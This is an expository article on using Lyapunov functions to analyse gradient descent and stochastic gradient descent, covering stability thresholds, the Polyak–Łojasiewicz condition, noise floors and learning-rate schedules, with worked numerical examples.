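# Lyapunov Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent: Convergence, Momentum and Generalisation

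## SGD as a dynamical system and what a Lyapunov function is

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are used to train nearly all neural networks. At each step, SGD changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a small random sample of the data. The parameters after a step depend only on the parameters before it and on the sample, so a training run is a dynamical system, which is a state together with a rule for how it changes. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative number computed from the state that never increases as the system runs. With a suitable Lyapunov function, an analyst can show that the system settles down without working out its path.

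### Training as minimisation

A model with parameters x has an error fᵢ(x) on the i-th of n training examples. The training loss is the average of these errors, f(x) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(x). For example, a model with a single parameter x might predict the output x·a from the input a, with two training examples: input 1 with output 1, and input 2 with output 4. If fᵢ is half the squared error, the loss is 4.25 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.2 at x = 1.8.

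The gradient ∇f is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. Here there is one slope, 2.5x − 4.5. At x = 0 it equals −4.5, so the loss falls as x grows. Gradient descent steps against the gradient,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. With η = 0.1 the first step goes from 0 to 0.45.

SGD uses the same rule but computes the gradient on a mini-batch, a random subset of the examples, which takes less computation. If each mini-batch holds one of the two examples, the slope at x = 0 is either −1 or −8, and SGD moves to 0.1 or 0.8. These average 0.45, the same as the full step. At the minimum, x = 1.8, the two slopes are +0.8 and −0.8. They cancel in the full gradient, but SGD uses only one of them at each step, so it moves to 1.72 or 1.88.

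A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The two-example loss has slope 2.5x − 4.5, which changes by exactly 2.5 per unit, so L = 2.5. The function x⁴ is not L-smooth for any L, because its curvature grows without bound away from zero. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic of curvature μ > 0, that is, f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y. The two-example loss has μ = 2.5 as well, while x⁴ is not strongly convex for any μ, because its curvature is zero at its minimum.

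The ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number. For the loss u²/2 + 50v², the curvature is 1 along u and 100 along v, so κ = 100 and the loss surface is a long valley with steep walls. A step size small enough to avoid diverging along v makes slow progress along u, so gradient methods converge slowly when κ is large.

The analysis above concerns only the training set. The generalisation gap is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source minus the training loss. If x = 1.8 has a training loss of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.5 on new points, the gap is 0.3. Weissmann's lecture notes, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), define most of these terms and treat minimising the training loss and generalising to new data as separate problems. Proofs about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

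### State, rule and equilibrium

In discrete time, a dynamical system is a map T that takes the current state to the next one. For gradient descent, T(x) = x − η∇f(x). In continuous time, a differential equation describes how the state changes. As the step size η approaches zero, gradient descent approaches the gradient flow dx/dt = −∇f(x), in which the state moves continuously. An equilibrium is a state that does not change under the dynamics. For both gradient descent and the flow, the equilibria are the points where the gradient is zero, which are the minima and any maxima and saddle points.

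The next step of a momentum method depends on the previous displacement as well as the present position, so the position alone is not a complete state. Mei and Bullo (2017), in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, show the standard solution of including earlier positions in the state, which turns a rule that uses several past positions into a one-step rule. The state of a momentum method is therefore a pair, either two successive positions or a position and a velocity.

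At each step, SGD applies a randomly chosen map, with one map for each possible mini-batch. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat this as a random dynamical system and point out that a minimum need not be an equilibrium of it. In the example above, SGD does not stay at the minimum, x = 1.8. If the first training example had been input 1 with output 2, x = 2 would fit both training examples exactly, so every mini-batch gradient would be zero there and SGD would stay put.

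Large networks are often in this second situation because their parameters outnumber the conditions the data impose. The perfect fits then typically form a surface. Chemnitz and colleagues give a small example, the loss (1 − uv)² in two parameters, which is zero all along the curve uv = 1. Such a loss cannot be strongly convex because it is flat along the curve of solutions. Strictly speaking, theorems that assume strong convexity apply only to simpler problems.

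### Lyapunov's idea and his conditions

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method in 1892, in a thesis on the stability of motion. The physical picture behind it is a weight on a spring with friction. Friction drains energy and nothing replaces it, so we know the weight must come to rest, even without a formula for its position at each moment. Lyapunov saw that the same argument works with any function that behaves like energy.

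Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, set out the conditions for a map T, which they assume to be locally Lipschitz (near any point it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor). Shift coordinates so that the equilibrium sits at 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function if

- V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and
- V(T(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x in the region under study.

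Then the equilibrium is stable, meaning that for any distance ε there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that it is stable and nearby states converge to it. To guarantee convergence from every starting point, V must also grow without bound as ‖x‖ does, because otherwise V could keep decreasing while the state escaped to infinity.

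The proof considers the states near 0 at which V lies below some low level. If the level is low enough, this set fits inside any given ball around 0. V cannot increase, so a state that starts in the set can leave it only by jumping in one step to a separate region where V is also low. Such jumps are possible in discrete time, but continuity of T rules them out close to the equilibrium, where a single step cannot move the state far. If V strictly decreases away from 0, it converges to some limit c. If c were positive, the state would stay in a shell around 0 where V falls by at least a fixed amount γ > 0 per step, so V would eventually drop below c, which is a contradiction. Hence c = 0, and the state converges to 0.

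In continuous time, the same conditions apply with the derivative dV/dt in place of the one-step difference. For gradient flow, the obvious choice of V is the excess loss V = f(x) − f*, where f* is the lowest value of f. The chain rule gives dV/dt = −‖∇f(x)‖², which is never positive.

Conversely, Bof and colleagues prove that a Lyapunov function exists if nearby states converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. They construct it by summing ‖x‖² over the next N steps of the trajectory. This construction is of limited practical use because it requires the trajectories that the Lyapunov method was meant to make unnecessary.

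### When the function only fails to rise

The energy of a weight on a spring with friction does not quite meet the strict condition. Let the weight have position x and velocity v, with dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −λx − γv, where λ is now the stiffness of the spring and γ the friction. Its energy E = λx²/2 + v²/2 changes at the rate −γv². This rate is zero whenever v = 0, including at the far end of each swing, away from the resting place. Lyapunov's theorem therefore guarantees only that a weight starting close to its resting place stays close, although it does come to rest there.

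LaSalle's invariance principle, which Krasovskii and LaSalle published independently around 1960, handles this case. In the version of Bof and colleagues, Ω is a closed and bounded set that the state never leaves, and V does not increase on Ω. Let E₀ be the set of points in Ω where V stays the same over one step, and let M be the largest subset of E₀ that T maps onto itself. Every trajectory starting in Ω then approaches M. For the weight, E₀ is the line v = 0. The weight can stay on that line only if its acceleration is zero, which requires x = 0, so M contains only the resting point and the weight converges to it. Polyak's heavy-ball momentum method is a discrete analogue of this system, with the loss in place of the spring's energy, so the same difficulty arises with momentum.

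LaSalle's principle also suits losses with many minima, since V need not vanish at a single point. For this case, the appendix to *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) defines V as a function that is constant along trajectories starting in a chosen set and strictly decreasing along all others. For gradient flow, V is the loss and the chosen set is the set of equilibria, where the gradient is zero. Bounded trajectories therefore approach this set, but they may approach a saddle point rather than a minimum, and the principle does not give a convergence rate.

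The requirement that Ω be bounded is easy to overlook. The continuous-time statement in *A survey on Lyapunov functions for epidemic compartmental models* omits it, and without it the conclusion can fail. For example, under gradient flow on f(x) = e⁻ˣ, the loss falls forever, no point has zero gradient, and x goes to infinity. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, classifiers on linearly separable data, where the loss tends to zero while the parameters can grow without limit.

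### The 2/η threshold on a quadratic

Let f(x) = λx²/2 with λ > 0. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηλxₖ = (1 − ηλ)xₖ.

Try V(x) = x². It is zero at the minimum and positive elsewhere, and over one step it changes by

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) = ((1 − ηλ)² − 1)xₖ² = −ηλ(2 − ηλ)xₖ².

With a positive learning rate, this is negative exactly when ηλ < 2. V then falls at every step, and the iterates converge to the minimum from any starting point. The table shows three learning rates for λ = 1 and x₀ = 1.

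| η | Factor 1 − ηλ | x after steps 1, 2, 3 | V after steps 1, 2, 3 | V after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.063, 0.016 | 0.00000095 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.81, 0.656, 0.531 | 0.12 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 1.21, 1.464, 1.772 | 6.7 |

At η = 1.9, each step overshoots the minimum but lands a little closer to it, so V decreases throughout. At η = 2.1, the overshoot grows with each step. At η = 2, the iterate alternates between 1 and −1 forever. V is then constant along the iterates, so the equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable. LaSalle's principle can't establish convergence here because the change in V is zero everywhere.

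With many parameters and f(x) = xᵀHx/2, gradient descent changes the component of x along each eigenvector of H independently, as in a one-dimensional problem. All the components shrink only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. In the valley u²/2 + 50v², the sharpness is 100, so η must be below 0.02 and the u-coordinate shrinks by less than 2% per step.

Other losses are approximately quadratic near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and the same threshold applies there. Chemnitz and colleagues show that if η times the sharpness at such a minimum is below 2, gradient descent converges to it from a set of starting points with positive volume. If the product exceeds 2, the starting points from which gradient descent stays nearby and converges have zero volume, so a random start has probability zero of being one of them.

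Gradient flow has no such threshold. On the quadratic, its solution is x(t) = e^(−λt)x(0), which converges however large λ is. The instability comes entirely from taking finite steps, so it does not appear in an analysis of the flow alone.

### Three properties called stability

The word "stability" has different meanings in writing about SGD. In Lyapunov's theorem, an equilibrium is stable if states that start near it stay near it. This depends on the dynamics as well as the point. For example, the minimum of the quadratic is stable under gradient flow but unstable under gradient descent with η = 2.1.

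Practitioners call a training run at a given learning rate η unstable when its loss oscillates or blows up. The usual test compares the sharpness at the current parameters with 2/η, whether or not an equilibrium is nearby. In networks trained at large learning rates, the sharpness often stays close to 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. The test is less clear with mini-batches, because their noise can raise the loss even at a small learning rate. Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore count SGD as stable at a point if the loss does not rise on average over the possible next mini-batches.

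Algorithmic stability measures how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. In the two-example problem, changing the first output from 1 to 3 moves the best x from 1.8 to 2.2 but doesn't affect the stability of training, because the sharpness stays at 2.5 and so the largest safe learning rate stays at 0.8. Algorithmic stability, not the stability of training, leads to bounds on the generalisation gap.

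A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run exponential rate at which trajectories near a given trajectory or equilibrium separate or merge. It differs from a Lyapunov function, which an analyst proposes and then proves an inequality about, possibly over the whole space. On the quadratic with λ = 1, the exponent is log|1 − ηλ| per step, or about −0.69 for η = 0.5, −0.11 for η = 1.9 and +0.10 for η = 2.1, so here its sign leads to the same conclusion about stability as V = x². For SGD, Chemnitz and colleagues compute the exponent from the product of the random matrices that describe successive steps near a perfect fit. A negative exponent there implies convergence with positive probability from some nearby starting points, which is a much weaker result than having a V that decreases everywhere.

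### What the analyst has to decide

Lyapunov's theorem gives no procedure for finding V, and several choices come before any proof. One is whether to analyse the algorithm itself or a differential equation that approximates it. The equation is usually easier, and its analysis can guide that of the algorithm. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) studies optimisers that need no preset learning-rate schedule. It uses the form of a function found for the differential equation as a guess for the algorithm, and then needs an extra term for the gradient noise.

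The choice of Lyapunov function matters just as much, because with a poor one we may only be able to prove a slower rate than the true one. In *Convergence analysis of dynamical systems for optimization by an improved Lyapunov framework*, Tabei and Tanaka (2026) follow earlier work and subtract a time-varying multiple of the squared distance to the minimum from the excess loss. With that change and a computer-assisted search, they match an existing rate or improve on earlier ones.

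The assumptions determine which problems the theorem covers and limit its conclusion. If V never increases, the system is stable. If V shrinks by a fixed factor ρ < 1 at every step, it is at most ρᵏV(x₀) after k steps, which gives a convergence rate. With noise, the conclusion may apply only to an average or to the best point of the run. For separable data and any learning rate, Emmanouilidis and colleagues bound the smallest expected loss reached so far. Their bound on the loss at the final step holds only while the run stays inside a low-loss region, and a single unlucky mini-batch can push it out.

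## Proving convergence without noise

Convergence proofs without noise follow the same steps whatever the Lyapunov function. One picks a function V, differentiates it along the gradient flow with the chain rule, and bounds the derivative using an assumption about the loss. If dV/dt ≤ −cV with c > 0, V decays at least as fast as e^(−ct). If the assumption gives only dV/dt ≤ 0, V never exceeds its starting value, and the argument gives a rate only if V depends explicitly on time. For gradient descent, the one-step change in V contains an extra term due to the finite step size. Below, x* is a minimiser and every gradient is exact.

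### Three candidates along the gradient flow

Start with the excess loss, V = f(x) − f*, whose derivative along the flow is −‖∇f(x)‖², as before. This gives no speed, because the gradient could be tiny while the loss is still high. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition excludes that case. It requires, for some μ > 0 and all x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*).

Substituting it gives dV/dt ≤ −2μV, so the excess loss at time t is at most e^(−2μt) times its starting value.

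Strong convexity implies the PL condition with the same μ. Weissmann proves this by minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over y. The left side becomes f*. The right side is smallest at y = x − ∇f(x)/μ, where it equals f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). Rearranging the resulting inequality gives the PL condition.

Next take the squared distance, V = ½‖x − x*‖², whose derivative is −∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*). If f is convex, it lies above its tangents, so

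∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ f(x) − f* ≥ 0,

and the distance to x* never grows. Under μ-strong convexity the inner product is at least μ‖x − x*‖², which is 2μV, so the distance itself shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

Convexity alone gives no exponential rate, since the loss may be arbitrarily flat near its minimum. It does give a rate of 1/t, through the time-weighted sum V = t(f(x) − f*) + ½‖x − x*‖². The product rule gives

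dV/dt = (f(x) − f*) − ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) − t‖∇f(x)‖².

By the tangent inequality, the first two terms add up to at most zero, so V never increases. It starts at ½‖x₀ − x*‖² and is at least t(f(x(t)) − f*) at time t, so f(x(t)) − f* ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2t). *A Systematic Approach to Lyapunov Analyses of Continuous-Time Models in Convex Optimization* (Moucer, Taylor and Bach, 2022) gives this proof and takes the function from earlier work on Nesterov's method.

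### The descent lemma

Gradient descent moves in a straight line for a whole step, and the gradient may change along the way. For an L-smooth loss, the descent lemma bounds the damage:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

To prove it, write f(y) − f(x) as the integral over s from 0 to 1 of ∇f(x + s(y − x))ᵀ(y − x). The gradient at x + s(y − x) differs from ∇f(x) by at most Ls‖y − x‖, so replacing it with ∇f(x) changes the integral by at most ∫ Ls‖y − x‖² ds = (L/2)‖y − x‖².

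Now put y = xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ):

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖².

This is where the restriction on the learning rate enters. The lemma guarantees a decrease only if η < 2/L, the same threshold as on a quadratic of curvature L, but now for every L-smooth loss, convex or not. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L). Under the PL condition this is at least (μ/L)(f(xₖ) − f*), so

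f(xₖ₊₁) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(xₖ) − f*).

For smaller learning rates the factor is 1 − ημ. Without the PL condition, summing the decreases over k steps at η = 1/L shows that at least one iterate has a squared gradient norm of at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/k, but that iterate may be close to a saddle point.

### The two proofs side by side

Here g denotes ∇f(xₖ) and d denotes xₖ − x*. In the discrete version of the time-weighted sum, t = (k + 1)η, the time after the step.

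| V | Derivative along the flow | One step of gradient descent: the flow's part | Term that discretisation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| f − f* | −‖g‖² | −η‖g‖² | at most (Lη²/2)‖g‖² |
| ½‖x − x*‖² | −gᵀd | −ηgᵀd | exactly (η²/2)‖g‖² |
| t(f − f*) + ½‖x − x*‖² | (f − f*) − gᵀd − t‖g‖² | η[(f − f*) − gᵀd − t‖g‖²] | at most (η²/2)(1 + Lt)‖g‖² |

The added term is a multiple of η²‖g‖², so it becomes negligible relative to the other terms as η goes to zero. The discrete proof works if a negative term in ‖g‖² can offset it. For the excess loss, that term is −η‖g‖², and at η = 1/L the added term cancels half of it. Each step is therefore guaranteed to multiply the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L, whereas the flow's guaranteed factor over the same time is e^(−2μ/L), or roughly 1 − 2μ/L.

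The squared distance has no such term to spare, so the assumptions have to supply one. For a loss that is both L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, Weissmann uses the inequality

gᵀd ≥ (μL/(μ + L))‖d‖² + ‖g‖²/(μ + L).

If f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth with minimiser x*, then ⟨∇f(x), d⟩ ≥ μL/(μ + L) ‖d‖² + ‖∇f(x)‖²/(μ + L), where d = x − x*. The last term offsets the discretisation error η²‖∇f(x)‖² as long as η ≤ 2/(μ + L), so each step of gradient descent multiplies ‖d‖² by at most 1 − 2ημL/(μ + L). At the largest permitted η, each step multiplies the distance ‖d‖ by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = L/μ.

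For the time-weighted sum, take η = 1/L. Convexity takes care of (f − f*) − gᵀd, and the remaining terms add up to −k‖g‖²/(2L²), so V does not rise. After k steps it is at least (k/L)(f(xₖ) − f*), which gives

f(xₖ) − f* ≤ L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k).

Weissmann notes that the 1/k rate holds for every η below 2/L, with a constant that worsens as η approaches that limit. The rate cannot be improved for this method, as *Acceleration Methods* (2021) shows with the Huber loss, a parabola around the minimum that continues as straight lines on either side. If the parabola ends at a distance ‖x₀ − x*‖/(2k + 1) from the minimum, gradient descent is still on the straight part after k steps, and its excess loss is L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2(2k + 1)). The bound is therefore at most about twice the true worst case.

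### An example with μ = 1 and L = 100

Consider the valley u²/2 + 50v² again, and ask how many steps cut the excess loss to a thousandth of its starting value.

| Source of the number | Learning rate | Start (u, v) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from convexity alone | 0.01 | (1, 0) | 100,000 |
| Bound from the PL condition, factor 0.99 | 0.01 | any | 688 |
| Gradient flow, time converted at 0.01 per step | – | (1, 0) | 346 |
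| Actual run | 0.01 | (1, 0) | 344 |
| Actual run | 0.01 | (1, 1) | 115 |
| Actual run | 2/101 ≈ 0.0198 | any | 173 |

The convex bound is weak because it has to cover losses that are nearly flat, and this one is not. The PL bound is off by a factor of two on the floor of the valley because the descent lemma allows for curvature 100 in every direction, but the curvature along u is 1. The true discretisation term along u is a hundredth of the lemma's, so the run nearly matches gradient flow.

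The starting point also matters. From (1, 1), the v-component accounts for 99% of the loss, and the first step at η = 0.01 removes it. At η = 2/101, each step multiplies the size of both components by 99/101. This factor equals (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so no proof could give a better rate for strongly convex losses in general.

### Choosing and weighting a candidate

The choice of V starts from the quantity we want to bound. Converting a bound on one quantity into a bound on another is possible but weakens it. Bansal and Gupta (2017), in *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods*, convert from loss to distance by using smoothness at the start of the run and strong convexity at the end, which multiplies the bound by κ. In the example, this method guarantees a thousandfold cut in squared distance after 1,146 steps, compared with 346 steps if V is the squared distance throughout.

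The available assumptions then narrow the choice of Lyapunov function. The squared distance needs convexity or something close to it. The excess loss needs only smoothness to decrease, but a convergence rate also requires the PL condition. Under convexity alone, the analyst has to combine the two functions and choose how to weight them.

Bansal and Gupta build all their proofs on the form a(f − f*) + c‖x − x*‖², with weights that may change over time. Suppose c is constant and a grows. After the tangent inequality, the derivative along the flow is at most

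(a′ − 2c)∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) − a‖∇f(x)‖²,

where a′ is the growth rate of a. Convexity makes the inner product non-negative, and it can be far larger than the squared gradient. The proof therefore needs a′ ≤ 2c. A larger a gives a better bound, so the best choice is a′ = 2c, and c = ½ gives a = t. Moucer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a matrix condition that holds exactly when V is non-increasing for every convex loss, which lets a computer do the search.

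V can rise if the weight on f − f* grows too fast. For example, the Huber loss with L = 1 equals |x| − ½ beyond |x| = 1. If the flow starts at x = 10 and the weight is 2t instead of t, V rises from 50 to 63.5 by time 3. With weight t, it falls to 44. Bansal and Gupta find that t(f − f*) without the distance term can also rise, but slowly enough that using it weakens the bound only by a logarithmic factor, from 1/k to (1 + ln k)/k.

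Another way to find a Lyapunov function is to guess the convergence rate first. Weissmann recommends multiplying the error by a function γ(t) that represents the hoped-for rate, adding a non-negative auxiliary term, and checking whether the total decreases. The exponential rate fits this scheme with γ(t) = e^(2μt) and no auxiliary term.

Without convexity, the inner product can have either sign, which is the usual symptom of a bad candidate. For example, the loss (1 − uv)² has gradient (0, −2) at the point (1, 0). There, the inner product ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) is +2 for the minimiser (1, 1), so the flow moves closer to it, and −2 for the minimiser (−1, −1), so the flow moves away from it. No positive weight on the distance corrects this. One has to drop the distance, assume something that fixes the sign, or add a term that cancels the product. *Stochastic first-order methods* (2019) proposes a systematic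 way to design and check such functions for a class of methods that includes momentum, for which choosing a function is even harder.

### What the PL condition allows and what it rules out

Polyak and Łojasiewicz published the condition independently in 1963. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) gave it its current name and showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity that researchers had since proposed.

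The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality can hold for a loss with many minimisers. The least-squares loss ½(u + v − 1)² satisfies it with μ = 2, although the loss is not strongly convex, because every point on the line u + v = 1 is a minimiser. Some non-convex losses also satisfy it, such as x² + 3sin²x, whose second derivative is −4 at x = π/2. In a two-dimensional example that Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) call the "toilet flush" in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, the negative gradient can point away from the minimiser. The squared distance to the minimiser then fails as a Lyapunov function, but the excess loss still falls exponentially.

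The parameters still converge. Under the PL condition, √(f − f*) falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2) times the speed ‖∇f‖ of the flow. The remaining path is therefore no longer than √(2(f − f*)/μ), so the flow converges to a point. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for gradient descent, which does not guarantee that the limit is the only minimiser.

Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, prove that the PL condition is necessary as well as sufficient for an exponential rate. Suppose that, from every starting point x, one step with η = 1/L multiplies the excess loss f(x) − f* by at most ρ < 1. By smoothness, a step cannot lower the loss by more than 3‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Hence (1 − ρ)(f(x) − f*) ≤ 3‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which is the PL condition with μ = L(1 − ρ)/3.

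The PL condition is hard to check because the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. The constant μ can also be tiny. For least squares it is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, and if μ/L is one millionth, a thousand steps are guaranteed to remove only 0.1% of the excess loss. The 1/k bound for convex losses may then be more useful. The PL condition is also not enough to give the faster rate that Nesterov's method achieves on strongly convex losses.

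The PL condition rules out every stationary point that is not a global minimum, since a zero gradient forces f(x) = f*. Standard neural-network losses have such points, so the condition cannot hold for them globally. For example, the loss (1 − uv)² has zero gradient at the origin, where its value is 1. But half its squared gradient equals 2(u² + v²) times the loss, so the inequality holds with μ = 2 wherever u² + v² ≥ 1. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so a run that starts at (1, 0) stays in this region, and its loss falls at least as fast as e^(−4t). Proofs for actual networks use similar local versions of the condition. Early proofs required very wide networks, squared error and a perfect fit to the data, and later work has relaxed all three.

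## Adding the noise of mini-batches

A well-chosen Lyapunov function V falls at every step with exact gradients, but it can rise with mini-batch gradients because a single mini-batch may push the parameters away from the minimum, as in the two-example problem. The proofs therefore use the drift, which is the change in V over one step, averaged over the possible mini-batches. Noise adds a positive term of order η² to the drift, where η is the learning rate, while the useful decrease is of order η. A smaller η makes the noise matter less but slows progress.

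### One noisy step

Let G be the mini-batch gradient at x, so that x₊ = x − ηG. Assume that G is correct on average, E[G] = ∇f(x), which holds if SGD draws each mini-batch uniformly at random. Assume also that its variance E‖G − ∇f(x)‖² is at most σ² at every x, and that f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth. Take V = ‖x − x*‖². Expanding the square and averaging over the mini-batch gives

E‖x₊ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2η∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) + η²E‖G‖².

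The mean square of G is the square of its mean plus its variance, so E‖G‖² ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖² + σ². Two more inequalities are needed:

- Strong convexity gives ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ f(x) − f* + (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².
- Smoothness gives ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f*), because an exact gradient step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L) and cannot take it below f*.

Substituting both,

E‖x₊ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖x − x*‖² − 2η(1 − ηL)(f(x) − f*) + η²σ².

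If η ≤ 1/L, the middle term is never positive, and dropping it leaves the recursion that Weissmann proves in this way:

E‖x₊ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖x − x*‖² + η²σ².

Over k steps, the noise terms form a geometric series with sum at most η²σ²/(ημ), so

E‖xₖ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵏ‖x₀ − x*‖² + ησ²/μ.

Far from the minimum, the first term dominates and the error shrinks exponentially, as it does without noise. Once the squared distance falls to a noise floor of about ησ²/μ, the expected decrease ημ‖x − x*‖² is offset by the noise term η²σ², and the bound no longer guarantees progress. Halving η halves the noise floor but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach it.

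### The exact floor on a quadratic

For f(x) = λx²/2 with gradient noise of mean zero and variance σ², the recursion is exact:

E[x₊²] = (1 − ηλ)²E[x²] + η²σ².

The mean square stops changing when it equals η²σ²/(1 − (1 − ηλ)²) = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). With λ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 0.053, compared with the general bound of 0.1.

The gap comes entirely from the term that the proof dropped, because the other inequalities are equalities on this quadratic. The dropped term here is −ηλ(1 − ηλ)x², and keeping it would have turned the factor 1 − ηλ into (1 − ηλ)². Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains*, obtain the factor (1 − ημ)² for all smooth, strongly convex losses when η ≤ 2/(μ + L). This gives a floor of ησ²/(μ(2 − ημ)), which the quadratic attains.

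The table gives the mean squared distance for λ = σ = 1 from a start at x₀ = 10.

| Steps | General bound, η = 0.1 | Exact, η = 0.1 | Exact, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.3 | 1.53 | 66.9 |
| 60 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.0093 |

The larger learning rate does much better for the first 100 steps but worse in the end, which is why people change the learning rate during a run.

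### Constant, decaying and stagewise learning rates

With a constant learning rate, SGD can reach a squared distance ε from x* only if the noise floor is below ε. Setting η = με/(2σ²) puts the floor at ε/2, and SGD then needs about (2σ²/(μ²ε)) ln(2‖x₀ − x*‖²/ε) steps.

A decaying learning rate removes the logarithm. One schedule that Weissmann analyses is ηₖ = 2/(μ(k + 2κ)), which starts at 1/L and falls like 1/k. Write m = k + 2κ and suppose that the expected squared distance at step k is at most γ/m. The recursion bounds the next one by

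(1 − 2/m)γ/m + 4σ²/(μ²m²) = γ/m − (2γ − 4σ²/μ²)/m².

If γ ≥ 4σ²/μ², this is at most γ/m − γ/m², which is less than γ/(m + 1), so the bound carries over from each step to the next. The bound holds at the start if γ is also at least 2κ‖x₀ − x*‖². The error therefore falls like 1/k.

This schedule requires a good estimate of μ. If the true curvature is 0.1 and ηₖ = 1/k, then even without noise the distance shrinks only like k^(−0.1), and after a million steps it is still about a quarter of its initial value. *Strong error analysis for stochastic gradient descent optimization algorithms* (Jentzen, Kuckuck and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem with ηₖ = α/k^ν for any α > 0 and 0 < ν < 1. The root-mean-square distance is then of order k^(−ν/2), which is slower than the best possible k^(−1/2). The paper proves the same order for higher moments by using ‖x − x*‖^q as the Lyapunov function and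 working up through q = 2, 4, 6 and so on.

Stagewise schedules keep η constant for a while and then cut it, often by half. Suppose a stage begins with a squared distance of at most 4ησ²/μ. After ln 4/(ημ) steps, the recursion gives at most 2ησ²/μ. This is 4ησ²/μ for the halved η, so the next stage starts under the same condition and takes twice as long. Each stage halves the error and the last one accounts for about half of all the steps, so the error again falls like 1/k. Under the PL condition, *SGD for Structured Nonconvex Functions* (2020) gives an explicit rule that keeps the learning rate constant for a number of steps fixed by L, μ and a noise constant, then switches to roughly 2/(μk).

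Gradient descent needs about log(1/ε) steps, while SGD with these schedules needs about 1/ε. But each gradient descent step uses all n examples, so SGD can still require less computation when n is large and the required accuracy is modest.

### What to assume about the noise

The bounded-variance assumption fails even in the two-example problem. The two slopes are x − 1 and 4x − 8, so the variance is (3x − 7)²/4. It equals 0.64 at the minimum and 12.25 at x = 0, and it grows without limit as x moves far from the minimum.

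Growth conditions allow for this. The one that Weissmann calls the ABC condition is

E‖G − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ A(f(x) − f*) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C.

The derivation above still works, because the term −2η(f(x) − f*) absorbs the first two contributions if η ≤ 2/(2L(1 + B) + A). The recursion is unchanged except that C replaces σ². The maximum learning rate is smaller, but the rate of convergence stays the same.

If every example's loss fᵢ is convex and L-smooth, such a condition holds automatically. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that

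E‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ 4L(f(x) − f*) + 2σ∗²,

where σ∗² is the variance at the minimum. The proof splits ∇fᵢ(x) into ∇fᵢ(x*) and the change since x*, which convexity and smoothness control. For η ≤ 1/(2L) the floor is then 2ησ∗²/μ. In the two-example problem L is 4, the larger of the two curvatures, although the average loss has curvature 2.5. At η = 0.1 the bound on the floor is 0.051, and the exact value is 0.015.

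*SGD* (Gower, Loizou and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar condition, expected smoothness, to find the mini-batch size that minimises total computation. This size grows with σ∗² and is one example when σ∗² = 0.

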